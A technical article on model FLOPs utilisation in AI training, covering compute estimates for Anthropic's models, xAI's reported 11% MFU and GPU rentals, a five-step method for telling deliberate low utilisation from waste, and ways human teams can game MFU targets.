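Estimates of training compute depend on many assumptions. In a LessWrong discussion that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 8-bit format, equivalent to the work of some 50,000 H100s. The revised guess is 16-bit training on about 25,000 H100s, which would cut the total FLOPs to a quarter. It also assumes 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and half as many training tokens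 per parameter.

Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation for serving the models to customers, from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. This affected the estimate because Nesov inferred the size of the models partly from what they cost to serve. So the estimate of training compute fell without any change to the assumed MFU in training. All the new values are still guesses, chosen to fit one published upper limit, and a different set could fit just as well.

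The disclosure also affects proposals to control AI development by monitoring large clusters. backslashN called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because capable models may need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. An inspector who counted chips would have the same difficulty as any other outsider in converting that count into training compute, unless the agreement also gave access to the training logs.

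Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold, which would be less sensitive to guesses about the largest runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. It can't verify this because they also keep their figures secret.

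With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the 100,000 H100s in the example would exceed it at an MFU of 1.3%, so no plausible error in the assumed MFU would change the answer. The uncertainty would instead affect runs about a tenth of the size. The outsider who assumed 40% for Beam's pretraining would have estimated a total just over the new threshold, when the true total was a third of the threshold.

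## How can a deliberate low figure be told from waste?

Some low figures are plainly waste. Researchers at an NVIDIA robotics lab were training an experimental robot model on 256 H100s when they noticed that the GPUs were doing less arithmetic than expected. They noticed because the lab's job scheduler displays every job's OFU, the estimate that Pedersen and colleagues derive from the GPUs' own counters. The researchers then recorded the run with a profiler, which logs what each chip and host computer does from moment to moment.

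They found that someone had switched on a PyTorch debugging option and merged the change into the lab's main code. The option makes PyTorch check every exchange between GPUs by having the host computers run an extra exchange. The trace contained 15,360 send and 7,560 receive operations from these checks. The GPUs waited for the checks, so their matrix units were idle for most of each step. When the researchers removed the option, OFU rose 2.5 times.

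If the arithmetic per step stayed the same, each step became 60% shorter, and about 102 GPUs could have done the work the 256 had been doing. The checks can help an engineer find a communication bug, but they didn't help this run.

The low reading did not show the cause. A team that had deliberately spread a small batch over many GPUs might have had the same OFU. Pedersen and colleagues treat OFU as a coarse signal of a problem's size and use a profiler to diagnose the cause. The researchers investigated because the figure was lower than they expected. This suggests a first criterion: somebody should have predicted a deliberately low figure before the run began.

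### The 11% at xAI

The most widely reported low figure, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is hard to judge because outsiders rarely know what a company expected. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described an internal memo sent that April by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article gives no percentage.

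The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and that its MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who saw the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the publication that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%, but that 11% was "appallingly low". Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* also reports a target of 50%.

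The Information points out that training is bursty. Researchers use many GPUs at once, then far fewer while they study the results and decide what to try next. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of the story, also attributes the low figure to limited bandwidth and delays when tens of thousands of GPUs synchronise.

Slow synchronisation lowers the MFU of the job itself, but a quiet period between jobs lowers the figure only if the company divides by the combined peak of all the GPUs it owns, including idle ones.

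Some of the coverage also confused the 11% MFU with the share of GPUs in use. Wccftech's headline says xAI uses 11% of its GPUs, but every GPU could be busy at an MFU of 11%. Wccftech also gives fleet-wide figures of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. Those numbers match the MFU of Llama 3 and PaLM respectively, so they probably describe single, well-tuned runs.

Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* treats the fleet as equivalent to about 60,000 GPUs. That figure is 11% of 550,000, but it assumes the 60,000 would run at their theoretical peak. At an MFU of 40%, the same work would take about 150,000 GPUs.

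### Training jobs or the whole fleet?

If the 11% is the average MFU of xAI's training jobs, the company had a serious problem. GMT8 Press' *Transitioning computing power services provider to generate revenue* describes the figure this way and compares it with 35–45% for the industry. NVIDIA's fleet is a fairer comparison than a flagship run. General language-model training there averaged 17.2% by the hardware counters, so xAI's average would have been about a third lower, a much smaller gap than the one with the industry figure.

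The other possibility is that xAI divided its useful arithmetic by the peak capacity of its whole fleet. The figure would then be 11% if a third of the GPUs were training at a reasonable 33% and the rest were idle or doing work that the formula doesn't count.

Reinforcement learning could have the same effect. An anonymous Hacker News commenter argued that readers were confusing fleet utilisation with MFU, and that such a low figure would be unsurprising if xAI was doing a lot of reinforcement learning. Beam's reinforcement-learning setup would have an MFU below 4% if the calculation included the GPUs that generated attempts. If xAI's setup had a similar MFU and its other training ran at 30%, reinforcement learning would need to occupy nearly three-quarters of the fleet to bring the average down to 11%.

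That share is large but not impossible. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that xAI's unique reinforcement-learning method might let it overtake its main rivals. This suggests that xAI took this kind of training seriously, but it isn't evidence of how many GPUs the method used.

Nicolls's memo is the best evidence of real waste, because an executive is unlikely to call a deliberate trade-off embarrassing and promise to fix it in two months. But Nicolls had only just taken over, and new managers have reasons to be harsh about what they inherit. Musk had already written in March that xAI "was not built right first time around".

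The 50% target, if Wccftech reported it correctly, also suggests that the figure covered training jobs, because better training software couldn't raise a whole fleet to 50% if most of its GPUs were idle or generating text. The target was ambitious even for training jobs, since Llama 3 reached 38–43%, but companies sometimes set targets they can't reach.

### What renting out the GPUs shows

SpaceX soon began renting the GPUs to other companies. In April it agreed to let Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, train models on them. Cursor said a shortage of compute had been holding it back. In May, according to Fortune (2026), SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, and a few weeks later it promised Google about 110,000 for $920 million.

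Those prices are roughly $5.30 and $11.50 per GPU-hour. The difference is probably due at least partly to different chips. SpaceX's decision to rent out the GPUs showed that it valued the income more than what its own teams would have done with them. This is weak evidence about MFU, because a company with excellent training software might have made the same choice at those prices.

Peers, in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm*, took the deals as a sign that xAI had more capacity than its own model, Grok, needed. Developers of leading models usually want all the compute they can get. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks SpaceX's coming stock-market listing, a real shortage of compute elsewhere and an advantage in running data centres all probably played a part.

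*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) gives the most specific account, which is technical. It cites people familiar with the matter, who said that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three data centres. The links between Colossus 1, the oldest, and the other two sites, more than ten miles away, were too slow, and ageing network equipment made this worse. Colossus 1 also mixed chip generations, so in a joint run the faster chips would have had to wait for the slower ones.

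This would explain a low MFU for any run that tried to join the sites. Joining them is an extreme way to add accelerators to finish sooner or train a bigger model, and the team may well have expected to lose some utilisation. But by Ludlow's account the loss was too great to be worthwhile. A tenant that didn't need to synchronise the sites would avoid the problem. Anthropic, for example, was short of capacity to serve its customers, and a small group of GPUs can answer a customer's request without the rest of the cluster.

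Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, concluded from the same reporting that SpaceX had no surplus capacity and couldn't make the site work for Grok. But Ludlow also writes that the company wasn't using all its capacity, and that renting out Colossus 1 kept the newer sites free for its own AI development.

That doesn't seem to have lasted. In late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as users of the newer site alongside SpaceX's own AI unit. Colossus 2 has more uniform chips, so the faults of Colossus 1 can't fully explain the renting. Around the same time, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reported that the new name was "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". If the story is true, Musk saw the renting as a sign of weakness.

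The size of the deals doesn't settle the question either, because the fleet was growing. Anthropic and Google were to get 435,000 GPUs between them, not far short of the 500,000 that xAI reportedly had in the spring. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April SpaceX put its capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s, and Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 alone is 1.475 million.

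xAI's training probably did have real faults, given Nicolls's memo and Ludlow's sources, but the 11% can't show how much of the loss they caused. To work that out, an outsider would need to know which GPUs xAI counted, how many of them were idle or doing reinforcement learning, and what MFU its largest runs reached. The number format matters as well, because 11% of an 8-bit peak is the same speed as 22% of the 16-bit peak. It would also help to know what MFU the tenants got from the same machines. If another company's training software reached 35% on Colossus 2, for example, the hardware there couldn't be the main reason for xAI's low figure.

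### A test in five steps

A team can use its own logs to find out far more about a low figure. The five steps below start with the easiest checks.

The first thing to check is the FLOP count, because a wrong formula can hide a fault or suggest one that isn't there, as happened with NVIDIA's miscounted jobs. A quick check is to compare MFU with a reading from the hardware counters. If MFU is much higher than the counter reading, the formula probably counts too much. If the counter reading is up to about a third higher than MFU, the difference may only reflect recomputation. A larger gap, such as an MFU of 18% against a counter reading of 30%, can't be explained by recomputation alone. The formula may be leaving something out, or the chips may be doing matrix work outside the forward and backward passes, such as the weight updates of an optimiser like Muon.

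The next step is to use a profiler to divide the lost time by cause. For example, a run with an MFU of 20% might take two seconds per step, when the model's arithmetic would take 0.4 seconds at the hardware's peak speed.

| Part of the step | Time | Lost compared with peak |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix kernels | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Other kernels | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Communication that delays computing | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
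| Idle time | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |

In the Piper formula, the compute fraction is 50% and hardware efficiency is 40%. If the GPUs are idle because training data arrives late, fixing that would raise MFU to 25%. The communication might be a necessary part of using a large cluster, or it might come from a misconfiguration like the one in the robotics lab, where the clue was heavy traffic between host computers that should have had almost nothing to send. Running the same per-device work on a single accelerator also helps, because it removes communication and shows how much of the loss comes from the kernels.

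The next step is to measure throughput at several cluster sizes, with the same model and global batch. The three hypothetical jobs below all have an MFU of 20% on 4,096 accelerators.

| Job | MFU on 1,024 | MFU on 2,048 | MFU on 4,096 | Extra throughput from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| B | 21% | 21% | 20% | 90% |
| C | 39% | 38% | 20% | 5% |

Job A fits the pattern of a fixed wait in every step. Its team added accelerators to finish sooner, and their marginal utilisation shows whether the extra speed is worth it. Job B loses most of its throughput at every size, so adding accelerators for speed doesn't explain the loss. The cause could be a fault or a deliberate choice such as an MoE design. Job C scaled well until the last doubling, which added almost no throughput. Such a sudden drop suggests a slow server, a layout that no longer fits the network,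 or a batch too small to divide any further. The team should go back to 2,048 accelerators until it finds the cause.

The fourth step is to identify and quantify the benefit of accepting the loss. For a larger cluster, this is the days saved, and for an MoE model, it is the FLOPs saved at the same quality. If nobody on the team can name a benefit, or the benefit no longer matters, the loss is probably waste. The loss from the debugging option falls into this category because its benefit ended when the debugging did.

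The last step is to ask whether the team could get the same benefit at a higher MFU, which separates deliberate losses from waste. Choosing an MoE design doesn't make every loss in the run deliberate. Sun and Waleffe recovered a lot by rearranging the layers, and Reflection cut Beam's step time by 10% with one new kernel. A run at 20% can therefore be partly a good decision and partly waste.

The answer also depends on what a fix costs compared with what it saves. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, Reflection's new kernel saved roughly 250,000 GPU-hours, or about $760,000, over Beam's pretraining. A 10% saving on a one-day, 256-GPU experiment is worth about $1,800, which might not pay for an engineer's time. Leaving that loss alone is reasonable, even though it does nothing useful for the run. A fix is worth more if the same fault affects many jobs. The robotics lab's debugging option was in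 its main code, so it may well have been slowing other jobs too.

### What to measure beside MFU

MFU doesn't measure how long a run takes, what it costs or how good the model is. The example below compares three plans for reaching the same target loss. It assumes H100s at $3 per device-hour and an MoE model that needs well under half the FLOPs of the dense one.

| Plan | MFU | FLOPs to the target | Goodput | Days | Device-hours | Cost |
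|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4,096 GPUs | 40% | 6 × 10²⁴ | 90% | 48 | 4.7 million | $14.0 million |
| Dense, 8,192 GPUs | 30% | 6 × 10²⁴ | 85% | 34 | 6.6 million | $19.8 million |
| MoE, 4,096 GPUs | 22% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 90% | 36 | 3.5 million | $10.6 million |

The plan with the lowest MFU is the cheapest and takes only two or three days longer than the fastest. A manager who chose the plan with the highest MFU would get the slowest one.

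Time to a target loss is probably the most useful measure to use alongside utilisation, because it reflects both hardware speed and how much the model learns from each token. It would have accounted for the slightly higher loss of Hu's FP4 run. It is only a fair comparison between models that use the same training data and tokenizer. Teams also can't wait for full runs to finish before choosing between them, so they have to rely on shorter trials.

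Device-hours measure how much hardware time a run used to finish sooner, and they should include any idle spares. Goodput accounts for the crashes and restarts that MFU misses. It is best combined with the average MFU over all steps, because steady-state MFU leaves out the slow steps after a restart.

Cost per unit of quality is harder to define. Dividing dollars by benchmark points favours weak models, because each further point usually costs more than the one before. It is better to fix a level of quality and compare what each plan spends to reach it, as the table does. That level has to reflect what the team wants from the model. A target loss on short documents would include the cost of Beam's long-context training but not its benefit.

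### How teams can game an MFU target

A manager who sees only MFU may be tempted to set a target for it, and teams can meet a target without training any better. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* mentions that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to report better usage. Machine Heart's explanation is that a team with low utilisation might lose its GPUs. Both accounts are second-hand, but the incentive is plausible. Reruns would make xAI's 11% harder to interpret, because some of it could have been pointless work.

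A team can also raise its MFU in less blatant ways. It can count full attention where causal attention would be correct, or measure a low-precision run against the 16-bit peak. It can enlarge the batch to keep the GPUs busy, even though the model then learns less from each token. It can move a run to a smaller cluster and finish later, or choose a dense model when an MoE model would cost less.

A company can also raise its average MFU by cutting the jobs that lower it. If large runs use 80% of the GPU-hours at an MFU of 30% and small experiments use the rest at 10%, the average is 26%. Cancelling the experiments raises the average to 30%, but the company then uses a fifth fewer GPU-hours and loses the source of most of its new ideas.

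Hardware counters prevent the tricks that depend on the formula or the choice of peak. They don't detect wasted work, because rerunning a test keeps the matrix units as busy as running a new one, and unnecessary recomputation raises the reading. It would be safer to compare each job with the MFU its own design should reach, using a formula checked by someone outside the team. An MoE run predicted to reach 22% would then pass at 21%, while a dense run predicted to reach 40% would need an explanation at 30%.
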